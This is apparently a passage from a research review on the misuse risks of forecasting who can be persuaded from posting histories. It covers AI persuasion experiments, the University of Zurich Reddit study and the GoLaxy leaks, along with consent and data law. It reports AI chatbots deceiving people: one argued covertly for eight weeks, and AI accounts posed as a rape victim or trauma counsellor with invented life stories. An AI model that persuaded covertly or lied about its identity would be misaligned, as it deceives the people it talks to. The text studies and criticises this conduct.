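A model can be wrong about most of the people it flags and still save a campaign money. Suppose 5% of 10,000 people will shift. A model catches 60% of them and wrongly flags 20% of the rest, so it flags 300 people who will shift and 1,900 who won't. The share of flagged people who really shift is

300 / (300 + 1,900) = 14%

About 14% of the flagged people would shift, nearly three times the base rate of 5%. To reach 300 people who are about to shift, a campaign would have to contact 2,200 flagged people, compared with 6,000 chosen at random. But anyone who assumed that a particular flagged person would shift would be wrong 86% of the time. The example also assumes that the model catches 60% of the people who shift, and current models have caught far fewer.

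Whether the flags would help a persuader depends on uplift, which is how much a message raises a person's chance of shifting. Suppose the average uplift is one point, so that 2,200 messages sent at random produce 22 extra shifts. If the message raises everyone's existing chance by a fifth, sending the same number to flagged people will produce 60. If it adds one point to everyone's chance, the flags make no difference. If flagged people respond half as strongly as the average person, the campaign will produce only 11, fewer than it would without the model. All three outcomes are possible with the same threefold concentration of shifters among flagged people, so a reviewer cannot infer a forecast's persuasive value from its accuracy.

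### What personal data has added in experiments

Most experiments with personal data have measured the value of tailoring a message, not the value of choosing whom to contact. The researchers send everyone in the treatment groups a message and vary which message each person gets, or how well it fits them.

An early benchmark is a study by Ben Tappin, Chloe Wittenberg and colleagues, which MIT News described in *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think* (2023). In 2022, the team tested many video adverts on more than 23,000 people. The adverts were about an immigration bill or a universal basic income (UBI), a regular government payment to everyone. A model then learned from the responses which advert worked best for which kind of person. In a second phase, over 5,000 people saw either a random advert, the advert that had done best overall, or the one the model chose for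 them.

Choosing adverts by a single characteristic, such as party affiliation, was up to 70% more effective than showing everyone the best advert. Adding more characteristics, up to four, brought no further benefit, and the advantage of targeting varied considerably between the two issues. A campaign could get most of this benefit without reading anyone's posts, since the voter register records party affiliation in many US states.

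Tailoring the text itself has generally done less well. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts had GPT-4 write messages for readers with particular political and demographic attributes. The tailored messages moved opinion by 4.83 points on average and the untailored ones by 6.20, but the difference was not statistically significant. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (2025), messages from an AI changed attitudes by 2.5 to 4 points, again with no evidence that tailored messages were more persuasive than a single generic one.

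*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reported what looked like a much stronger effect. The 900 participants held short online debates with either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. The odds that participants would agree more with their opponent were 81% higher when they faced GPT-4 with this information than when they faced a human without it.

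This comparison changes both the opponent and the information, so it cannot show what the personal data contributed. Measuring that requires comparing GPT-4 with and without the data. The original article described this difference as statistically significant, but an *Author Correction* (2026) reported a calculation error. The corrected estimate is that the data raised the odds by 48.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.9% to +127.6% (P = 0.07). With only 150 debates in each group, the benefit could be large or nonexistent. Human debaters did not measurably benefit from the same information.

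*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) gives the most precise estimate of how much personalisation adds to persuasion. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 language models. The researchers personalised the conversations in three ways. They put the participant's initial attitude and reasons for it into the model's instructions, trained models on data that also included nine demographic and political details, and used all this information to select replies. On average, personalisation increased the persuasive effect by 0.43 percentage points (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than 1 point in any experiment. Instructing the models to provide facts and evidence, instead of simply to be persuasive, raised the effect more, from 8.3 to 10.6 points.

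Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each reply would change the participant's opinion. A chatbot then generated at least 12 possible replies at every turn and used the one predicted to be most persuasive. This made open-source chatbots 2.3 points more persuasive, and one small chatbot's effect rose from about 6 points to 9. For chatbots from the leading companies, the average gain was only 0.6 points. Predicting which reply would work therefore helped some chatbots more than knowing about the recipient did. However, the predictor was trained on opinions measured before and after conversations, and the deltas on r/ChangeMyView cannot replace those measurements.

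There is little evidence on posting histories themselves. In *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech*, Cima, Miaschi and colleagues (2026) generated replies to 128 toxic comments from political communities on Reddit. Some versions of their system used ten of the commenter's earlier comments, and others used a summary of twenty. Simple versions that combined the surrounding conversation with the user's history improved persuasiveness ratings, but several other kinds of tailoring made the replies worse.

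Crowd workers judged whether a reply would persuade the comment's writer, but the researchers did not test the replies on the writers. Such judgements are a poor substitute for measured effects, and Chen, Kalla and colleagues warn in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) that the two are rarely correlated. Cima and colleagues themselves cite a field experiment in which replies tailored to the hateful post could increase toxicity, while generic warnings reduced later hateful posting.

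### Predicting belief change in conversations with AI

*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can predict how much a conversation changes someone's beliefs. The researchers had 1,035 people in the United States and Britain ask GPT-4o for advice on everyday matters such as loneliness, investing and data privacy. In some conversations, they gave the chatbot a hidden aim, such as making the user more dependent on it. Participants rated a related belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers revealed the hidden aims at the end.

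Four language models then read each conversation and the first rating, and predicted the second. Their predicted changes had correlations of 0.38 to 0.46 with the actual changes, where 1 would be perfect. The typical error (root mean square error) was between 20 and 22 points. This is hardly better than predicting the average change every time, which would have given an error of about 22 points, the standard deviation of the actual changes. Adding demographic details and personality scores gave no consistent improvement. GPT-4o's correlation fell from 0.460 to 0.453, while DeepSeek-V3.1's rose from 0.384 to 0.424.

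Even these results overstate what a persuader could predict in advance. The models were given the whole conversation, including any point where the user began to agree, while someone choosing whom to contact would have only what people had written earlier. The models also predicted the total change in a person's rating, some of which might have occurred without the conversation.

Shen and colleagues applied existing methods for detecting manipulation or judging persuasive language to the same conversations. Of nine measures, only a general rating of persuasiveness correlated significantly with the size of the belief change, at 0.14. A filter that looks for manipulative language may therefore miss many of the conversations that change beliefs most.

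### Covert persuasion in everyday use

People in survey experiments have agreed to read a message or hold a conversation. To test persuasion without that commitment, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters from three US states to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, the chatbot was instructed to argue covertly against some participants' views on universal basic income (UBI) for eight weeks, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The other participants used an unmodified version during those eight weeks, and some of this second group then had a single, openly persuasive conversation about UBI.

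The eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation moved them by 0.36. For a proposed universal basic income (UBI) of $1,500 a month, these effects correspond to changes in support of 1 and 21 percentage points. The 1-point estimate is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The researchers had chosen UBI because they expected opinions on it to be easy to move.

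The effect was smaller partly because the chatbot seldom had a chance to bring up UBI. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the participants it was supposed to persuade never encountered the subject, even though the researchers added features to encourage talk about economics. Among participants who encountered the subject because of the chatbot's instructions, the estimated effect was 0.068 standard deviations, still only about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. A passing remark probably persuades much less than a sustained argument.

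The experiment also included something close to a forecast from past behaviour. Velez and colleagues replayed each participant's earlier conversations with the persuasive instructions switched on, to predict how often the chatbot would find an opening with that person. The third of participants with the most predicted openings had 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest. Yet covert persuasion had no greater effect on people with more predicted openings. A model trained to predict people's responses might identify persuadable people better.

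### How much small gains matter

These results are fairly reassuring. A good generic message already achieves most of the available effect, and posting histories would have to improve on information that is easier to get, such as party affiliation. A change of stance also may not lead to action. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found no correlation between the effects of AI conversations on attitudes and on behaviour. How much people said they had learned was strongly correlated with the effect on their support for a petition (r = 0.87), but not with the effect on whether they signed it (r = −0.15). A campaign that used forecasts of stance changes to choose people or messages could therefore do badly at winning signatures, donations or votes.

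The opposing view is that small effects add up across a large population. In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting in the age of generative artificial intelligence* (2024), Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky estimated that matching political messages to readers' personalities would persuade 2,490 more people in every 100,000. They based this on how persuasive readers found the messages, so the true figure could be very different. But Velez and colleagues acknowledge that even the covert effect they measured could matter in a close election. If 1% of voters change sides in a referendum with 100,000 voters, the margin changes by 2,000 votes.

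AI may also make persuasion cheaper. Chen, Kalla and colleagues estimated that persuading one voter costs $48 to $74 with a chatbot, compared with $100 with traditional campaigning, including the cost of getting people's attention. Traditional methods were still much easier to expand, since few people will start a political conversation with a campaign's chatbot. The chatbots were about as persuasive as videos and campaign adverts.

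In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, more recent models moved opinions by 4.6 points more than elite competitive debaters did. Of the people who had initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human persuader. When the researchers limited the AI to human writing speed and message length, its advantage over debaters who had received extra coaching disappeared. That advantage seems to depend on supplying a lot of information quickly, which works only on people willing to read it.

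Forecasts are more useful when contacting people is expensive, as with paid adverts or canvassers. If it costs almost nothing to contact another person, a campaign can contact everyone and has little reason to choose, so cheaper and more persuasive messages do not necessarily make forecasts more valuable. Forecasts are also more useful when every contact increases the risk of discovery. Participants who used the covertly persuasive chatbot were somewhat more likely to say that it was trying to persuade them, and less willing to recommend it. A secret operation might therefore value a short list of recipients more than an open campaign would.

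### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have compared messages targeted using forecasts from posting histories with messages targeted at random. Estimates of how much the forecasts would help a persuader therefore rely on studies of other kinds of personal data and other ways of using it.

A suitable study would recruit adults who agree to share their posting histories and calculate a forecast score for each person before anyone receives a message. The researchers would then randomly assign participants, regardless of score, to receive a persuasive message or an unrelated one. A few weeks later, they would ask about participants' stances in a survey, which would include people who had stopped posting. As in the financial aid study, the researchers could then estimate what would have happened if they had sent the message only to the people with the highest scores.

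Evaluators should compare the forecast with simple rules as well as with chance. If choosing people by their current stance or party works equally well, the rest of the posting history adds nothing. A test of tailored messages needs a further control, because a message might seem better just because it is more specific. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) included this control in a test of donation appeals by showing each participant appeals that matched their own profile, appeals that matched a false one, and generic appeals.

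The data from such a study would be sensitive because it would link people's posting histories to their measured responses, and a persuader could use it to train an uplift model. A reviewer should therefore ask whether any of a project's data comes from randomly assigned messages. A model trained on the results of a randomised experiment can estimate uplift directly, while one trained only on posts may not reliably predict who can be persuaded.

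## Listing the possible misuses and the people they would harm

Forecasts of opinion shifts could do the most harm when used by someone who does not need to persuade anybody, such as a government looking for people whose loyalty is wavering. The government can act on a forecast even if it is usually wrong, while a campaign or a fraudster also needs to know how people would respond to a message. There seems to be no public case of anyone using a model of opinion shift to choose targets, though a University of Zurich experiment on r/ChangeMyView and documents leaked from GoLaxy, a Chinese data company, come close.

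### Covert political persuasion and foreign influence

In covert political persuasion, a party, a lobby group or a firm working for one tries to change people's views while hiding who is behind the message. It might use a stance forecast to find which of the other side's supporters are wavering and approach them first. Those people cannot consider the source when they judge the message. If enough of them change sides, the campaign wins by deceit, which also harms other voters.

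People already run influence operations without such forecasts. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts on X, probably fake, that posted comments written with ChatGPT blaming data centres for rising household electricity costs. Some firms also sell training in how to run these operations. In *BlackCore's Influence Operations for Hire* (2026), The Citizen Lab describes an Israeli company that trained government employees in Angola and supervised them as they launched one.

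A foreign government may want to weaken another country's support for an alliance or set groups there against each other. It usually knows less about its audience than a domestic party does, and posting histories could partly make up for that. But many foreign operations address a whole readership and have little use for individual forecasts. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* reported on a Russian and an Iranian operation that spread their messages through fake journalists and a think tank. AI can increase the quantity and quality of such campaigns, as DiResta (2026) writes in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, but it is still unclear whether they influence public opinion.

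Foreign operations can also hurt people without changing anyone's mind. In *Outsourcing Influence*, a study of Chinese firms that monitor and manipulate opinion, Ohlberg (2026) notes that even simple networks of fake accounts can silence people by mass-reporting their posts or flooding a forum at a sensitive moment. Chinese networks have harassed dissidents abroad in this way. Operators could use forecasts of opinion shifts to pick more targets, such as emigrants who seem to be turning against their home government.

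### Extremist recruitment and fraud

Extremist groups need very few recruits, so a model that is useless in an election might still help them. A recruiter who has time for long conversations with thirty people would benefit from a shortlist if it meant that five of the thirty were receptive rather than one. *Who Is at Risk?* estimates Reddit users' risk of radicalisation in order to limit the harm, but a recruiter could use its ranking as a list of prospects. The victims would be the recruits (who may be young or isolated), their families, and anyone the group attacks. This misuse is an inference from what the models do, and there is no recorded case of it.

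Fraudsters and high-pressure sellers want people to comply rather than change their stance. Someone who reconsiders Brexit after reading a good argument is not necessarily more likely to send money to a stranger, so a forecast about a political issue would be of little use to a fraudster. The written profiles that Park and colleagues' system produces would be easier to misuse, because they describe a person's values and concerns in plain words. A seller could also use them legally, for example to push expensive loans on people who worry about debt.

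Criminals already have other ways to find victims. Anthropic (2025) describes a chatbot for romance scams and a criminal who used AI to profile victims from data stolen by malware. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) also describes a network of fake dating apps. Stolen data and replies to a dating profile probably reveal more about who will pay than a history of political comments. Individuals bear the losses, and some cannot recover from them.

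### Repression of people whose loyalty seems to waver

A government or an armed movement may want to know who is about to turn against it. A stance classifier can find people who already criticise it in public, but a forecast can also flag people who have not yet written anything critical. Those flagged could face questioning, dismissal or arrest over an opinion they have never expressed and may never hold.

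Governments already use AI to look for critics. Al-Monitor's *China, Iran among countries that have used AI to aid spying* (2026) reports that Anthropic shut down several state-sponsored surveillance operations from China, Iran and west Africa between January and July 2026. Anthropic warned that governments are increasingly using AI to spy on ethnic minorities and dissidents. Ohlberg traces China's large market for monitoring software to a 2016 directive that made government bodies responsible for responding quickly to public anger. Chinese police, courts, hospitals and universities now routinely buy systems that are supposed to flag criticism before it spreads. These systems follow topics and trends, and forecasts of individual users' opinions would be an obvious addition.

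An inaccurate model could still harm people. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 users will turn against the government, and a model catches 60% of them while wrongly flagging 20% of the rest. It flags 600 people who will turn and 19,800 who won't. A campaign would consider its messages to those 19,800 people wasted, but a security service might not mind the errors, because warning or questioning loyal people also frightens everyone who hears about it.

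### Being labelled, wrongly flagged or afraid to post

Some harms begin as soon as a score exists. If a list of persuadable users leaks, many would assume the people on it are gullible, and employers, partners or fraudsters could treat them accordingly. The label is very hard to disprove because nobody can observe what those people would have thought without seeing a message. A user whom a model wrongly labels a Brexit supporter can at least cite their own posts as evidence.

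Well-meaning users of a model can cause harm too. A platform that acts on radicalisation scores might restrict someone who reads extremist forums to argue with their members. The person may never learn that a score was the reason, in which case they have no way to appeal.

People may also post less if they believe someone is profiling them. On r/ChangeMyView, users award a delta to a comment that changes their view. They have less reason to do so if each delta adds to a permanent record of how easily they are persuaded, and the forum would be less useful if they stopped. People who stop posting also drop out of the data, so later models would learn from an even less typical group.

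Research can distress the people it studies even when it doesn't try to influence them. Retraction Watch, in *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?*, describes researchers who withdrew a paper after extensive complaints from the community whose posts they had studied. The lead author, Minna Lyons, apologised for the distress. The researchers had stated in the paper that they had ethical approval, so a reviewer cannot rely on approval alone to predict how the people studied will react.

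### The University of Zurich experiment

The Zurich researchers, who have remained anonymous, wanted to know how well language models persuade people who do not know that they are taking part in a study. *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), their draft summary, sets out the design. Their system assigned posts at random to one of three kinds of reply:

- *Generic* replies used only the text of the post.
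- *Personalised* replies also used the traits that a language model had inferred from the poster's last 100 posts and comments.
- *Community-aligned* replies came from a model trained on comments that had earned deltas in the past.

A researcher read the top-ranked reply before an AI account posted it. The system skipped posts that required knowledge of recent events. It did not look for posters who seemed easy to sway, so the experiment tested tailored messages but not the selection of people.

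The draft summary, unlike the released comments, gives a result for each kind of reply. Personalised replies earned a delta 18% of the time, generic replies 17% and community-aligned replies 9%. With roughly 160 posts in each group, the true effect of personalisation compared with generic replies could be between about −7 and +10 percentage points, so the experiment gives no good evidence that the posting histories helped.

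Human replies earned a delta only about 3% of the time, but two problems weaken that comparison. The researchers replied to 1,061 posts and excluded 583 that had since been deleted. If posters who disliked the replies were more likely to delete their posts, the reported success rates are too high. Some of the AI accounts also posted made-up personal stories, an advantage that honest human commenters don't have.

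The researchers told the forum's moderators about the experiment in March 2025, after it had ended, and the moderators informed users on 26 April. The CMV Mod Team (2025) wrote in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* that they would have refused permission if the researchers had asked. AI accounts had posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The moderators objected to the collection of personal details from across Reddit without the posters' consent. They also said that the ethics commission had approved arguments based on values, and that the researchers had switched to personalised ones without consulting it again.

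Other critics were concerned about the forum as a whole. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes the information scientist Casey Fiesler, who called the experiment "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". Sara Gilbert, research director of Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked whether the forum could still serve its purpose if users no longer trusted that they were talking to people.

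The researchers replied that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules, and that telling users about the AI would have made the study impossible. They also pointed out that posters on r/ChangeMyView ask for arguments against their views, but inviting other people to argue doesn't mean agreeing to be told false life stories. The researchers also said they had checked every comment for harm, which weakens their defence because it means a person read the invented stories and let them through.

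At first, the university only gave the principal investigator a formal warning. It told the moderators that the project yielded important insights, that the risks were minimal, and that the ethics commission had no legal power to prevent publication. According to a report in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, the commission had warned the researchers that the study would be exceptionally challenging. It had also given them nonbinding advice to inform participants as far as possible and to comply fully with the platform's rules.

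Reddit then considered legal action, 404 Media reported in *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The university told Research Live that the researchers had decided on their own not to publish (*Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*). It also promised a stricter review process, including contacting online communities before an experiment begins.

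In 2026, Jaidka and Ahmed had a language model label the 1,532 released comments and checked samples by hand. In 43% of the comments, the AI account claimed an identity or background, and 65% appealed to personal experience, which language models don't have. About 75% cited outside sources such as studies or laws, and 93% disagreed with or corrected the poster. In earlier studies of the forum, most human comments made no claim to authority.

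They also report that 46% of the comments referred to the other person's identity. That count includes at least one general remark about teenagers, so it should not be read as the share of replies that used a poster's inferred traits. They did not test whether any of these features earned more deltas. The analysis does establish how often the accounts lied about who they were, but the accounts could have done that without reading anyone's posting history.

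### The GoLaxy documents

GoLaxy is a Beijing company that grew out of the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences and sells software for monitoring public opinion. In April 2025, a colleague sent Brett Goldstein, a researcher at Vanderbilt University, a link to 399 pages of its internal documents. The Record's *The GoLaxy papers* describes how he put parts of them into a language model to identify them, then turned to Brett Benson, a political scientist who reads Chinese and was sceptical at first. Vanderbilt has since put the papers online as *The GoLaxy Documents*, credited to Goldstein and Benson. The New York Times article *China Turns to A.I. in Information Warfare* (2025) reported that the source was apparently an employee unhappy about pay and working conditions. Most of the documents are undated, and most of the rest are from 2020, 2022 and 2023.

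In the documents, GoLaxy describes a "Smart Propaganda System" that collects millions of social media posts, builds profiles of individuals and writes messages for them. According to Goldstein and Benson in *The era of A.I. propaganda has arrived, and America must act* (2025), an essay that The Salt Lake Tribune reprinted, the system fits its content to a person's values, beliefs, emotional tendencies and vulnerabilities, and AI personas can then hold conversations with that person. Goldstein and Benson acknowledge that the documents contain no examples of such conversations.

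Most of the profiling focuses on influential people. GoLaxy claims that during the 2020 dispute over Hong Kong's national security law, it filtered 180,000 Twitter users down to about 3,000 key actors and over 100 opinion leaders. The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026) reports these figures from an analysis by Doublethink Lab, a research group in Taipei. The same analysis found 170 detailed files on Taiwanese politicians and about 23 million household registration records, roughly one for every person in Taiwan.

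A GoLaxy project described by the Taipei Times (2026) comes closest to sorting people by persuadability. GoLaxy planned to collect at least 50,000 news articles about Taiwan and divide the people named in them into hardliners, friends, a "swing group" and an objective group, with at least 1,000 key people in each. "Swing" might mean that GoLaxy thought these people could change sides, or only that they stood between the two camps. The groups came from news coverage of prominent people, and the published accounts don't mention a model that predicts changes of stance from posting histories.

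GoLaxy denies most of this. It told The New York Times that it had not built a bot network or a psychological profiling tool, had not done work related to Hong Kong or elections, and was independent of the Chinese government. It also said that its products rely mainly on open data and that it had not specifically collected data on US officials. But after the newspaper contacted it, the company removed references to its national security work from its website, and former US officials said that American spy agencies had information confirming its work for Chinese intelligence. This makes the denial of government links hard to believe, but it doesn't show that the company's claims about its technology are true.

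Those claims come partly from sales material, in which a company has reason to exaggerate. The New York Times could not establish whether GoLaxy had used the system to write and send targeted propaganda automatically, or how well its campaigns had worked. One effort used fake Facebook accounts to promote Elon Musk's praise of China's pandemic policy and seems to have made little difference. In Taiwan, the party that China opposed stayed in power after the 2024 election but was weakened. The US government saw no sign of a GoLaxy operation in the United States.

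Observers disagree about how far GoLaxy had progressed. Goldstein and Benson call AI propaganda "operational" and "sophisticated", and in Vanderbilt University's *AI propaganda has arrived* (2025) Goldstein describes tailoring messages to individuals as new. Ohlberg reports that the fake accounts in the files were in early development, that fully autonomous systems were still mostly in testing, and that the company was short of money and struggled to create personas on Facebook. Ohlberg's more cautious account fits the evidence better, since Doublethink Lab could confidently link only four social media accounts to GoLaxy.

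Published accounts differ even on simple facts from the documents. The New York Times reports profiles of 117 current and former members of Congress, while The Online Citizen reports data on all members of the 117th Congress, which would be over 500 people. Anyone who relies on a figure from the leak should check it in the archive.

### When choosing people who are easily swayed is manipulation

Both cases involve messages tailored to individuals. It is a separate question whether a persuader does wrong by choosing people because they are easy to sway. The argument that this is manipulation has four steps:

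1. Persuading people respectfully means giving them reasons that they can weigh and reject.
2. A persuader who picks people because they are easily swayed expects a message to work on them that would fail with others.
3. The persuader is therefore relying on their weak resistance, since the reasons in the message are the same for everyone.
4. Changing someone's view by relying on a weakness in their judgement is manipulation.

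The third step does not always follow. One person may be easy to sway because they are undecided and listen to evidence, while another may give in because they are lonely, frightened, or dislike conflict. The argument applies only to the second person. An uplift score does not show which reason applies, so a persuader who uses it without finding out cannot claim to be addressing open-minded people.

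All campaigners look for undecided voters, and they can reasonably say that this ordinary canvassing is not manipulation. That defense does not cover every use of a forecast, and three tests show why.

*Openness.* A canvasser who visits undecided voters says which party she represents, and she could tell them why she came without losing their goodwill. A persuader who chose people because a model predicted that they give in easily would lose their goodwill by telling them so.

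A canvasser's claims may be one-sided, but a voter can check them against the other party's, which isn't possible with invented experiences.

Some misuses exploit a person's weakness, such as the grief of someone who has just lost a partner and replies to every friendly message. Being undecided about a tax policy is not a weakness in this sense. A useful test is whether a persuasive message would still work if the person had more time, someone to talk to and the other side's arguments.

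The Zurich experiment fails the openness and truthfulness tests, but there is no evidence that it chose people for a weakness. If GoLaxy's system works as Goldstein and Benson describe, it fails the openness test because its personas are fake, and the weakness test because it fits messages to people's vulnerabilities. A lender that sends honest, clearly labelled adverts to people whose posts suggest gambling debts passes the openness and truthfulness tests but fails the weakness test. A health service that openly sends accurate vaccine information to people with unanswered questions passes all three, even if a model chose the recipients.

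Some would say that the test of weakness is too strict, since nearly all persuasion appeals to feelings. A speech that makes people angry about a real injustice uses emotion without exploiting anyone, because they would still be angry after looking more closely at the facts. One way to measure this is to compare a message's effect with how people's views change when they learn and discuss more. Cosmos Institute's *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* describes a benchmark built from four deliberative polls, in which 2,460 people gave their views before and after balanced information and discussion. The researchers assume that these changes mostly come from good influences and compare them with the effects of AI persuasion. The comparison can show that a message moves a population's views away from where discussion would take them, but not whether it exploited a particular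 person.

### Rating each misuse

A reviewer can rate the misuses of a particular project in five steps:

1. *Describe one misuse in a sentence.* Name the actor, the output they would use and the people they would use it on. "Someone could misuse the model" is too vague to rate.
2. *Rate the likelihood.* Ask whether this kind of actor has done something similar, and whether they could get hold of the output and would want it. Lack of skill is no longer a safe reason for a low rating. In cybercrime, Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes individuals running campaigns that would have taken many skilled operators a year earlier.
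3. *Rate the added help.* Compare what the actor could do with the output to what they can already do without it. AI is usually only one part of an operation, alongside ordinary websites and social media accounts, as OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) observes. A forecast adds little for an actor who lacks the other parts.
4. *Rate the severity.* Consider the worst plausible harm to one person, whether it can be undone, and how many people it could affect. Include those whom the model would flag by mistake.
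5. *Keep the three ratings separate.* An average can hide a rare but terrible outcome. If the added help is close to zero, restricting the project will not prevent the misuse, however severe it is.

Suppose a project releases a stance forecast for each named account. The forecasts are about as accurate as those of current models, and the release includes no data on how people respond to messages. Likelihood here means the chance that an actor would try to use these forecasts, not the chance that the actor would attempt fraud or propaganda at all.

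| Misuse | Likelihood | Added help | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert political persuasion | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Foreign influence | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Extremist recruitment | Low | Low to medium | High |
| Fraud and pressure to buy | Low | Low | High |
| Repression | Medium | Medium | High |

These ratings are judgements, and a second reviewer should make their own before seeing them. The rating for repression depends heavily on the subject and the country. Forecasts of attitudes to a ruling party in a country where police arrest its critics would deserve a higher likelihood rating than forecasts about Brexit. In the first two rows, the ratings for added help would rise if the project included results from randomly assigned messages, because a persuader could then estimate uplift. If the project published only totals for each forum, most of the ratings for added help would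 fall to almost nothing.

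## Deciding whether people's posts may be used: consent, platform terms and data protection law

Researchers can sometimes justify using public posts without asking each author, but the fact that the posts are public is not enough. Someone who argues about Brexit on an open forum has let strangers read their comments, but has not agreed to let a model infer what they will think next year. In the European Union, that inference counts as data about a political opinion, and researchers need a specific legal exception to make it. In the United States, an ethics board will often decide that the same project needs no review, but researchers in both places are still bound by Reddit's terms if they use its posts.

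### Whether posting in public amounts to consent

Adams (2024), in *'Scraping' Reddit posts for academic research?*, describes how scraping, the automated collection of existing posts, became more common when Covid-19 kept researchers from meeting participants in person. The usual defence of scraping without consent is that users know their posts are public. Petruzzellis and colleagues argued this for their study of r/ChangeMyView, a forum that anyone can read without an account and where thousands of people take part under pseudonyms.

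Asking for consent can also do harm. *What Parents Can See* (2026), a study of what Reddit users write about young people's AI companions, notes that seeking consent would have meant contacting many minors about sensitive disclosures. *Crossing Margins* (2024), a study of the ethical concerns that Reddit users raise about popular apps, gives as one reason for not asking that it might influence natural behaviour.

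These arguments work well for reading and counting posts, but less well for making predictions about individuals. People who post in public expect readers, who usually see one comment at a time and soon forget it. A model can combine ten years of comments and produce a claim that the user never made. Lowmanstone, Wan and colleagues (2023) built models of individual crowd workers in *Annotation Imputation to Individualize Predictions*, using each worker's ratings of short texts to predict the ratings that worker had not given. They warn that such models may learn to replicate parts of a person's identity, and urge anyone who builds them to obtain consent first.

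Persuadability is the clearest case, because users can reread their old comments and delete the embarrassing ones but can't see that the comments together mark them as easy to sway. Researchers still rarely ask users for consent. Zhao and colleagues say in their ethics statement that their volunteer annotators were fully informed about the study, but for the 500 Hacker News users whose stances the models predicted, they rely on the comments being public.

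### What users think of such research

In an early survey of Twitter users, published in 2018, Fiesler and Proferes found that 61% of the 268 respondents with public accounts had not known that researchers sometimes use tweets, and 65% thought researchers should not be able to do so without permission. About 27% would have been uncomfortable if a study used one of their tweets, and 49% would have been uncomfortable if it used their entire history. Yet when asked to imagine a university researcher requesting permission to use a tweet, 53% said they would give it and 14% would refuse outright.

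The most detailed evidence for Reddit comes from Gilbert, Shilton and Vitak's *When research is the context* (2023). In September 2020, they showed 403 American Reddit users 35 short scenarios each. The scenarios varied in who collected the data, what they collected, why, and whether users knew. Respondents rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed that each use was concerning and that it was appropriate.

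| Detail of the scenario | Concerning | Appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers ask for consent beforehand | 56.3 | 62.2 |
| Researchers tell users afterwards | 62.2 | 55.1 |
| Users never find out | 66.9 | 51.2 |
| Data are posts from throwaway accounts | 60.7 | 58.1 |
| Data are the full comment history | 63.7 | 53.8 |

Consent made the largest difference, raising ratings by about 11 points on each scale compared with never finding out. Using a full comment history lowered ratings by 3 to 4 points compared with using posts from throwaway accounts, which people often create to discuss something sensitive. Purpose also mattered, with combating online harassment scoring 62.9 for appropriateness and predicting a user's sexuality 49.4. Psychology researchers scored 60.2, but computer scientists (56.9) scored only slightly higher than advertisers (55.9).

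Respondents disagreed widely, with individual ratings typically about 30 points above or below the average. Gilbert and colleagues did not ask about predicting political stances or persuadability. Their respondents had also agreed to take a paid survey, so they may be more comfortable with research than other users. The results are good evidence that people want to be asked, but a reviewer can't use them to estimate how many users of a particular political forum would object.

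Some objections only appear after publication. The withdrawn paper that Retraction Watch reported on used posts from r/schizophrenia. One of the subreddit's moderators said users complained about the lack of consent, the risk of being identified, and the hypocrisy of discussing ethics in a paper without asking the people it was about.

Such disputes can disrupt other researchers' work. *Think about it like you're a firefighter* (2025) describes a survey of Reddit moderators that had invited 1,400 of 1,646 eligible communities by 26 April 2025. The researchers then stopped recruiting because an unrelated study conducted without community consent had caused widespread distrust of outsiders.

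### Four ways of asking

*Individual consent* respects each user's choice but is hard to obtain on a forum. The moderator survey's first invitations came from a new account, and there were so many that Reddit's spam filter soon hid them. People who have deleted their accounts cannot reply, and those who stopped visiting years ago probably won't. On r/Brexit, Rizoiu and colleagues found that 54% of the users who posted again in the next period took a side, compared with 42% of all active users, though the returning users held their positions less strongly. A sample of people who can still be reached would probably differ from the full set of users in similar ways.

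Refusals can distort the sample further. Suppose 500 of 5,000 users have changed their stance, and only 10% of them agree to take part, perhaps because they are embarrassed by their old comments. If 20% of the stable users agree, the sample will contain 50 users who changed and 900 who didn't. The rate of change in the data will be 5.3% instead of 10%, and a model trained on that data will underestimate how often people change their stance.

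Asking moderators for consent requires only one conversation per forum. Moderators know what their members would find intrusive, and they can object to harm that no single user would notice. Jaidka and Ahmed argue that the Zurich experiment raised questions about harm to the community that individual consent does not cover. *Beyond the Individual* (2025) uses the term "pseudo IRBs" for organisers of online communities who handle research requests, after the institutional review boards that approve research at American universities. Handling these requests takes time away from the organisers' other work.

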